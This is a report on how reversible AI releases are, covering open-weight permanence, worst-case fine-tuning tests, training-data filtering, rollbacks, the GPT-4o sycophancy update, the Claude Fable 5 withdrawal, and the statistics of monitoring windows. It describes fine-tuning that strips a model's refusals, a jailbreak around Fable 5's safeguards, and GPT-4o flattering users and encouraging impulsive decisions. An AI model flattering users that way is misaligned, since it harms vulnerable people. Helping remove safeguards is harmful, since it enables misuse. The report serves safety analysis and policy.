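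The permanence of a release matters most when the model can do serious harm. In July 2026, US and UK government testers tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, on all 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most severe outcome, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average.

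A model's size limits who can use a copy. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). CAISI ran a compressed version about half that size, which still needs at least six Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. But a criminal group can rent such chips from a cloud company.

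### What a hosted release leaves behind

A provider that switches off a hosted model cannot undo everything that people did with it. An exploit written with its help keeps working until the owners of the affected machines patch them, and a user who learned a laboratory technique from the model still knows it.

Weights can leak during the hosted stage, as Stable Diffusion's did in 2022. Theft may leave a developer in a worse position than publication would, because a thief can use the weights in secret while the developer believes it still controls every copy and defenders see no reason to prepare.

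Competitors can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation. They send the hosted model many questions, collect the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. The provider can close their accounts but cannot retrieve the answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios, and the suggestion is unproven. If it is correct, the outputs of two models whose weights were kept private helped train a model that anyone can download.

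Hosted release is only partly reversible, because withdrawing the model doesn't remove copies that others have trained on its outputs. Making such a copy, which is called distillation, takes money, time and many requests, which the provider may notice, and the copy may be weaker than the original. Publishing the weights gives everyone access to the complete model on the same day.

### Permanent losses from withholding

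Publishing a model after a hold gives people access to it but cannot undo any losses the hold caused. A pupil who leaves school in July gains nothing from a tutoring model released in September, and a company hacked during the hold cannot use the model to prevent that attack.

If a developer withholds a model's weights but keeps a hosted version open, this mainly hurts people who need their own copy, such as hospitals with confidential records. It also affects safety researchers, who often need to look inside a model. The release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent groups study a model close to the best available.

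People who hold a copy can also keep using it whatever the provider later decides. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality as requests came in, so it disabled both models worldwide, including for American customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Such an order could not have switched off an open-weight model on a customer's own machines.

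These losses are hard to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models, so they had to infer the benefits from research on open science and open-source software. The losses from a hold stop growing once the developer publishes, but the developer has no equivalent way to stop the harm from a mistaken publication.

### Testing the worst case

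A developer can do so little after publication that it has to judge beforehand what attackers could turn the model into. Testing the released version is not enough, because the test measures refusals that an attacker will remove. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried a more demanding method, fine-tuning the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as the researchers could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

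They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles of the kind used in security competitions.

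OpenAI's researchers compared the results with those of o3, a closed model the company had already placed below its "High" level of danger. A model rated High in biology would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and scored lower on the rest. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 overall.

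The hacking version improved little and stayed below o3. None of the models, o3 included, could break into a simulated computer network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but they would expose an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live system.

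According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. The company also judged that the model added little risk beyond what existing models already allowed.

The method has weaknesses that matter when a decision cannot be reversed. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model. Attackers can also keep trying for years, with methods that nobody had in 2025. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps of a real attack. A human uplift trial, which Zhang describes as comparing people who have the model with people who do not, would be a more direct measure.

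OpenAI's decision was also easier because the result was reassuring. The study shows how a company can look for a reason not to publish, but it doesn't show what a company would do if it found one. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, so that an attacker who removes its refusals still can't get that knowledge from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

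Their filter worked in two stages. A program searched each document for a list of key terms on the topics to be excluded, and passed more than 90% of documents without further review. A small language model then read the rest and decided which to discard. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every document containing a listed term, about 8% of the main training set.

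The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored no better than chance on one form of the biology test. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on biology papers related to the missing knowledge. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of this text. Earlier defences, which developers add after the main training, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

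That is a large improvement over a low starting point. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, so an attacker could continue for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing time. The collection of biology papers and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

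The protection also depends on what else an attacker has. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well. They reduced this problem with circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. However, a person who already has the right passage may gain little from the model.

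The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology. On a larger scale, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in gpt-oss's training and found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, which may explain why filtering worked less well. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work at all for hacking, since attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

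### Audits and the UK institute's ratings

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute rated the methods available to developers of open-weight models. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists training data curation and full-access audits among the most important, though the researchers call their ratings best guesses. In a full-access audit, outside examiners receive the weights and can fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

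| Method | AISI's assessment |
|---|---|
| Training data curation | Can resist malicious fine-tuning over ten times better than defences added after training |
| Full-access audits | Give a more rigorous estimate of worst-case harm than questioning the model |
| Tamper-resistant fine-tuning | Current versions fail after dozens of training examples, in minutes |
| Filters supplied with the weights | Trivial to disable, but useful against accidents and unskilled misuse |
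| Watermarks and tracing of models | Possible to evade with some effort, but still useful for investigators |
| Staged release | Allows the developer to monitor each stage before full publication |
| Halting downloads | Slows the spread of a model but cannot reverse it |
| Keeping a high-risk model's weights private | A strong defence against many later risks |

AISI's high opinion of data curation rests partly on its own work, because several of its researchers took part in the *Deep Ignorance* study.

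CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after Z.ai published the weights, so its findings could warn defenders but could not change the decision to publish. CAISI also left the model's built-in refusals in place, so it did not run the worst-case test that AISI calls crucial for open-weight releases.

### Controls that remain after publication

The most obvious way to limit a model after publication is to remove it from hosting sites. Most people find open-weight models on a few sites such as Hugging Face, so removal makes a model harder to find. But other users can upload it again, as they did with WizardLM-2. Sites can also be inconsistent about what they remove. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had removed several models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice but still hosted similar models of Joe Biden.

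Cloud companies and services that run open-weight models for customers have more control over the use of the largest models, because few people own the chips needed to run them. A service that runs GLM-5.3 can filter requests and close accounts, much as Z.ai can. This would stop some criminals, since even the ransomware group that investigators exposed in 2026 rented its models through a hosted service. A company that only rents out chips has less control, because it may not know which models its customers run. An attacker can also move to a less careful provider or buy the hardware. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

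Licences offer limited control over how people use published weights. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's Llama licence as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce. It forbids military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway. Z.ai did not try to restrict GLM-5.2 in this way and published it under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the model for almost any purpose.

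## Rolling back and recalling a model

When a release goes wrong, a provider that keeps the model's weights on its own servers can act against one user, switch off one feature or withdraw the whole model. It can undo most of these measures if the alarm proves false. How much harm they prevent depends largely on how fast the provider acts.

### From user limits to shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues call these measures "deployment corrections" and sort them into five groups. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most drastic, with a separate row for returning to an earlier version.

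| Measure | Examples | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking an account or a group; keeping access only for an approved list | The people shut out |
| Rate limits | Capping requests per hour, or the number of apps built on the model | Heavy users |
| Disabled features | Turning off fine-tuning; shortening the text the model can handle at once; filtering outputs | Everyone who relied on the feature |
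| Blocked uses | Banning high-stakes applications; stopping the model from browsing the web or operating other software | Customers who need those uses |
| Return to an earlier version | Sending all requests to the model's predecessor | Everyone, though the service continues |
| Shutdown | Taking the model off the market; cutting power to its servers; deleting it | Everyone |

An approved list lets a provider shut out the public in an emergency while keeping a hospital or a power company connected. It works only if the provider knows who its customers are. Paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but people who reach the model through another company's app are not.

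Some measures can run automatically. O'Brien and colleagues favour this where a person would react too slowly, such as when a model is about to output instructions for making a dangerous virus. Blocking the account after the user has received the instructions does not stop them from using them.

### Preparing for a withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their plan for using these measures from cybersecurity teams, who divide their response to a break-in into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

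During preparation, a developer lists the dangers it expects, decides what evidence would trigger a response and works out what customers will use if the model is withdrawn, which might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer also decides who has the authority to act. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a model starts giving strange answers at 1 a.m., and an automatic limit on bad responses cuts off most users. The security team finishes its analysis by 5 a.m. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down without asking. O'Brien and colleagues compare this authority to the cord on Toyota's production lines, which any worker can pull to stop work.

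Monitoring combines repeated tests of the deployed model, automatic scanning of requests and answers, and reports from users, researchers and journalists. Staff learn to ignore alarms if too many are false, and a patient attacker can spread suspicious requests over weeks so that none stands out. The paper therefore suggests a low threshold for mild measures, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown.

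Execution consists of containment, which stops the harm from spreading, for example by closing an account, and remediation, which fixes the cause. If a user has already circulated the design of a pathogen, the developer can no longer contain that design, but restricting the model can still prevent the next one. In the recovery stage, the developer tests the repaired model, ideally with outside help, before restoring access. The developer also investigates why its earlier checks missed the problem.

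The paper dates from September 2023, and providers have since made some of its emergency measures routine. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, small AI systems that check each request to its Claude Fable 5 model. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the fallback is immediate and affects only that request. Since September 2025, OpenAI has similarly moved some emotional ChatGPT conversations to a different model partway through.

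There has been less progress on deciding what should trigger a stronger response. In June 2026 Anthropic was drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

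### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented example of a rollback. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, and OpenAI updated the model every few months. The April update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

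The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that these users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone said it felt off, but the company gave more weight to the test results.

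OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. The model became sycophantic partly because a change in training rewarded it for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. The A/B test also measured what users liked, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away, many of them mocking. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

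The first users therefore had the flawed version for about five days. Noticing the problem and deciding what to do took about three of those days, and the full rollback took one. The prompt change was quicker and eased the problem until the rollback was complete.

The rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. Altman, the company's chief executive, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI did not make a less flattering model the default until it released GPT-5 on 7 August, more than four months after the March update.

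During 2025, The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases don't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis, and the withdrawn update was live for only five days that year. But they suggest that the more serious problem was in the versions OpenAI left running.

OpenAI was poorly placed to notice this harm because its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of distress. In March, Altman and other leaders had received odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. These users were delighted with the chatbot, so their reactions would have counted in the model's favour in an A/B test. The users whose complaints led to the rollback had recognised the flattery and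 were probably at less risk from it.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems of behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

### The interruption of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that the company wanted to keep running. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work.

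| Date (2026, US Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raises a concern about Fable 5 with White House officials |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an order from the Commerce Department |
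| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the order |
| 1 July | Public access to Fable 5 returns |

Fortune (2026) reported the conversation on 11 June, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructed the events of the following day. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials treated it as a national security threat, while Anthropic considered it minor.

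The order gave no reason. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instruction that, "until further notice", Anthropic must apply for a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Disobeying could bring civil or criminal penalties.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the government resorted to export controls only after Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. The source at Anthropic said officials had demanded a shutdown without explaining the threat. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

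The order covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, as it announced the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The order was formally a limit on users, the mildest measure in the table of corrections, but it caused a shutdown of both models.

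Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that the letter cites. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

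According to the essay, these provisions probably do not fit the case. Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but never its weights. US export officials have generally treated cloud computing as a service rather than an export, and they said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The government's best reply may be that a foreign company could use the answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. But officials do not consider it an export to give a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it.

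Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the legal framework plausible on its face. For example, a dangerous answer might itself count as controlled technology. But he noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and that blocking every foreign user would be justified only if Anthropic's filters did not work.

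The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it. In July the official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

Access returned in steps, beginning with approved organisations. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also committed to giving the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, sharing information about serious jailbreaks and providing computing power for joint research. It described these commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. Lutnick wrote in the letter ending the controls that a licence was "no longer required",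 as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic removed the models less than five hours after the order arrived, but getting permission to restore them took 18 days. Providers and governments considering a precautionary shutdown should allow for this difference, since a pause meant to be short may last longer if officials must first agree that ending it is safe.

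### How fast a rollback has to be

A rollback can prevent only the harm that would have happened after it took effect. Three periods come before that point: the time to detect the problem (D), the time to decide on a response (S) and the time to carry it out (E). If a harm takes time H to run its course, a rollback prevents some of it only when

D + S + E < H.

Suppose a criminal group needs 72 hours of a model's help to complete an attack. A provider that takes 48 hours to notice, 12 to decide and 24 to withdraw the model needs 84 hours and finishes 12 hours too late. If it could withdraw the model in five hours, as Anthropic did, it would need 65 hours and stop the attack with seven hours left. But if it took a week to notice, even an instant decision and withdrawal would come too late.

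This condition is strictest for a harm that happens all at once. When a harm builds up, as in a series of frauds, a late rollback still protects the people the fraudsters have not yet reached. The harm from GPT-4o's flattery also built up, and OpenAI's five-day response spared most users much longer exposure to the worst version. The sycophancy in the March version lasted for months because the company was slow to recognise how serious it was, even though its engineers could replace a model in a day.

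Some harms happen before people can meet and decide to withdraw a model. In Anthropic's test on Firefox, Claude Mythos Preview built its first working exploit in just under an hour. An attacker who obtained an exploit that quickly would still have it even if the provider switched off the model within five hours. Only a safeguard that works during the conversation, such as an automatic filter, could stop the attacker from getting it.

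A provider that reacts faster decides on less evidence, so it will withdraw harmless models more often. The best responses to an early, uncertain alarm therefore take little effort and are easy to reverse. OpenAI's change to the system prompt, for example, took effect before the full rollback began, and the company could have reversed it if the complaints had proved mistaken.

### What a withdrawal costs

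Withdrawing a model usually causes more disruption the longer it has been in use. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few people depended on either. When a model is withdrawn, a business's product built on it may stop working or give worse results with a replacement. In some industries, an interruption could lead to deaths.

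The Fable 5 order interrupted customers after only three days, but many already used other Anthropic models for the same work. Four members of the House of Representatives still raised the issue of dependence in a letter of 18 June, which noted that companies, public agencies and researchers use such systems to find and repair security flaws (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Withdrawing a model to hinder attackers also takes it from these defenders.

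People can also become attached to a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and by Sunday Altman had promised to bring the old model back. OpenAI announced its return the following Tuesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman said users' attachment was stronger than with earlier technologies and called the sudden removal "a mistake".

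Two studies of posts with the hashtag #keep4o describe what these users had lost. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of an emotional relationship, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Other posts described GPT-4o as part of how people worked, and paying customers objected that they could no longer choose their own tools. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts and concluded that a newer model does not necessarily replace an old one for its users. By then, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days. Both studies drew on people campaigning to keep the model, so they cannot show how common such feelings were among all users.

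The protest complicated OpenAI's efforts to reduce sycophancy. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but some users experienced the same change as coldness. OpenAI gave them back a model they valued when it restored GPT-4o, but it also brought back some of the behaviour that had worried its safety staff.

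OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It explained that newer models offered more of the warmth people had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the model remained available to developers through the API, so even this withdrawal was partial.

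An emergency rollback can't wait until most users have moved on, as a planned retirement can, and it needs a good model to return to. When OpenAI withdrew a model, the previous version had some of the same fault, and going back further would have meant losing improvements in other areas. A provider can prepare by keeping an older version that it has tested for the likely problems and checking that customers' software still works with it.

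Companies also have commercial reasons to delay withdrawing a model. Withdrawal can damage their reputation, lead to refunds and send customers to competitors, and O'Brien and colleagues fear that careful companies will lose ground to careless ones. OpenAI felt this pressure after it made its chatbot safer. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its strongest competition yet. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

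Anthropic also had a great deal to lose in June 2026, having filed confidentially for a stock market listing a few weeks earlier. A company in that position is not a neutral judge of whether its model should stay online, though this doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to resist the government's demand. O'Brien and colleagues suggest reducing the conflict of interest through contracts. A provider can reserve the right to restrict a model in an emergency, exempt such cases from its uptime guarantees, and agree on refunds before a crisis.

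### Legal powers to order a withdrawal

A government can force a company to withdraw a model only if the law allows it. The United States has no general statute for withdrawing dangerous AI models, which is why the administration turned to export controls. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should replace such improvised orders with a defined process and clear standards. Days before the Fable order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had similarly called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions.

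Two bills would fill part of the gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over the internet. According to Rep. Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A developer cannot keep that ability over weights it has published, so the requirement would be hard to reconcile with open release unless lawmakers made an exception.

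The European Commission has a more direct power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request milder measures, such as better safeguards, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and well-supported concerns about risks across the EU. Under the Act's timetable, this power took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

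The procedure gives companies more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Commission can first open a dialogue with the provider and make any resulting promises legally binding. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, although the Commission can shorten this in urgent cases. Unless shortened, the process takes longer than the whole GPT-4o rollback and far longer than an attacker needs to build an exploit. It suits harms that build up over months better than harms that arrive within days.

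For a hosted model, a withdrawal under Article 93 could end access throughout the EU. For an open-weight model, it would achieve much less, because the request goes to the provider and other people already have copies. The provider could close its download page, ask hosting sites to remove the files and urge known users to delete theirs. Since the Act defines a recall by its aim, those steps might be enough to comply.

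The Act also gives authorities a way to reach some of those copies. Under Article 79, national authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk, and this could include a product built on downloaded weights. A hospital supplier or a software firm would have to obey such an order, but a criminal running the same weights on a private machine would be unlikely to receive one.

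## How long to watch before widening access

A provider can withdraw a harmful model only after someone notices the harm, and by then the whole public may be using it. A monitoring window is an attempt to notice harm sooner, while few people are exposed. Two weeks without detected harm is stronger evidence of safety if people used the model a lot, its harms come to light quickly, and the early users resemble the later ones.

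### The rule of three

Suppose a developer observes n conversations and finds no harm in any of them. The true rate of harm may still be above zero, because the developer may have missed a rare harm by chance. If each conversation independently has the same small chance p of causing harm, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

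If a hosted model handles one million conversations a day for 14 days without a detected harm, n is 14 million and the upper bound on the harm rate is about 2.1 in 10 million. A very popular service might handle a billion conversations a day, and that rate would then mean about 214 harms daily. Two weeks without a detected harm can't rule out that many, though it doesn't predict them.

The same arithmetic gives the chance that a harmful model passes the trial. If the true rate is one in 10 million, the model will cause 100 harms a day at full scale. During the trial it will cause 1.4 on average, and the chance that it causes none is e^(−1.4), or about 25%.

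A stricter bound requires far more conversations. To show that a model would cause less than one harm a day at a billion conversations a day, the developer needs three billion harmless conversations. That would take more than eight years at a million a day. At 100 million a day it would take only a month, but the trial would then expose a tenth as many people as the full release.

The rule also bounds only how often a harm happens, not how severe it is. A developer might accept 214 rude answers a day. But if a single event could kill thousands of people, no practical number of conversations without incident would be reassuring enough, and the developer has to rely on tests of what the model can do.

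### Harms that surface late

So far the calculation has assumed that the developer learns of every harm at once. In practice there is a detection delay, which a simple model can include. Assume that delays follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that each day the same fraction of the still-hidden harms comes to light. A harm that began t days before the window closed has then surfaced with probability 1 − e^(−t/m). If harms begin at a steady rate throughout a window of w days, the average of this probability is

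share seen = 1 − (m/w)(1 − e^(−w/m)).

With a mean delay of 60 days and a window of 14 days, about 11% of the harms that began during the window are visible when the developer decides. The bound is therefore about nine times weaker, at roughly 2 in a million, which allows nearly 2,000 harms a day at a billion conversations a day. The model that would cause 100 harms a day now has an 86% chance of passing.

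| Average detection delay | Share seen in 11 days | In 14 days | In 60 days | In 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 91% | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| 7 days | 50% | 57% | 88% | 96% |
| 60 days | 9% | 11% | 37% | 68% |

Even a window as long as the average delay shows only 37% of the harms, because many begin near its end. A window of 264 days, the time OpenAI took to release all of GPT-2, would show about 78%.

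Real delays are less regular than this. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery began immediately, while the worst effects on users took months to become known. For the PHP flaws of October 2026, CISA confirmed exploitation nine days after the first known attempt. If the average delay were nine days, a 14-day watch would reveal about half of such attacks.

A developer can also review early use again after widening access. If harms took an average of 60 days to surface, about 67% of those that began in the first fortnight would have surfaced by day 74. This second review can lead the developer to roll back a hosted model, but published weights cannot be recalled.

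### Early users, patient attackers and untraced harm

These formulas assume that early users are a fair sample of everyone who will use the model later, which they seldom are. A trial among staff, business partners and programmers includes few children and few people in distress, so it could run for months without incident and still reveal little about emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Repeated use by the same people also adds less evidence than the number of conversations suggests. Suppose 500,000 people held the 14 million conversations, and whether the model harms someone depends mostly on that person's circumstances. The number of independent trials is then closer to 500,000, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 harmed per million people. In a service with 500 million users, up to 3,000 people could be harmed at that rate.

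The window may also change how attackers behave. A criminal who uses a hosted model leaves records on the provider's servers and can lose the account, so if the developer has promised downloadable weights in two weeks, the criminal has a good reason to wait. A hosted trial with little visible misuse is therefore poor evidence of how attackers will behave after an open-weight release, and making the trial longer doesn't solve the problem.

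Some misuse is never traced to a particular model. A fraud victim sees a convincing message but not the software that wrote it. If investigators trace only one harm in ten to the model, the bound weakens tenfold again, to about 20,000 harms a day in the earlier example. Nobody knows the true fraction, because nobody can count the untraced harms. A developer can estimate part of it by asking its own testers to misuse the model in secret and counting how many its monitoring staff catch.

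### Counting use instead of days

Two windows of the same length can provide very different amounts of evidence. If 100 partners each send 50 requests a day for two weeks, the total is 70,000 requests, and the bound after a quiet trial is about 4 in 100,000. The service with a million requests a day gets a bound 200 times tighter over the same two weeks. Readers can therefore learn little from the announcement of a "two-week safety period" unless the developer also reports how much use it observed.

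A trial made up of short conversations also won't show what a model can do when it works alone for hours. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model completed 105 of the 869 attack-building tasks in ExploitGym with a two-hour limit per task, and 130 with a six-hour limit. A tester who allowed only two hours per task would have missed about a fifth of the attacks the model could complete in six.

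Calendar time still matters, because heavy use in one day cannot make a victim discover a fraud sooner. A window therefore needs a minimum amount of use to make the bound tight and a minimum number of days for the harms to surface.

### Stopping rules and random rollout

A developer that decides what counts as a worrying result only after seeing the results can rationalize widening access. Suppose it dismisses each harm it finds as a fluke and restarts the trial without changing the model. If it detects every harm immediately, the model that would cause 100 harms a day has a 25% chance of a fortnight without harm. Over four attempts, the chance of at least one such fortnight rises to 68%.

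A stopping rule set in advance prevents this. The rule defines what evidence counts as a harm, how much use the trial must include, and which results would lead the developer to widen access, extend the hold or withdraw the model. It should also name the person who applies it. For example, a developer might require 30 million conversations and at least 60 days, investigate the first confirmed case of harm and roll the model back after the third. OpenAI had no such rule when its staff said that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt off.

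Random rollout helps with the problem of unrepresentative users. The provider gives the new model to a randomly chosen share of its users and keeps the rest on the old one. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference in outcomes is probably due to the model. Comparing the groups can reveal harms that nobody could trace to the model in an individual case, such as a rise in signs of distress.

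The comparison needs large groups. Suppose each version has a million users, and 1,000 in every million show signs of a crisis in an ordinary week. In 95% of weeks, the two counts would differ by about 88 or less through chance alone. A 20% rise, or 200 extra cases, would stand out in the first week, but a 5% rise probably would not.

The provider also has to measure the right outcome, and OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update did not do so. Random rollout is little use for measuring harm from fraud or hacking, because the victims are usually in neither the group given access nor the comparison group. It is impossible for weights that anyone can download.

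### Kimi K3's 11 days

The Chinese company Moonshot AI opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *Kimi K3* (2026), showed a countdown to that date. A countdown makes for a weak monitoring window because it publicly commits the developer to a date before anyone knows what hosted access will reveal.

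The 11 days also included less new use than planned. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Existing customers could still supply evidence, but new ones couldn't join for much of the period.

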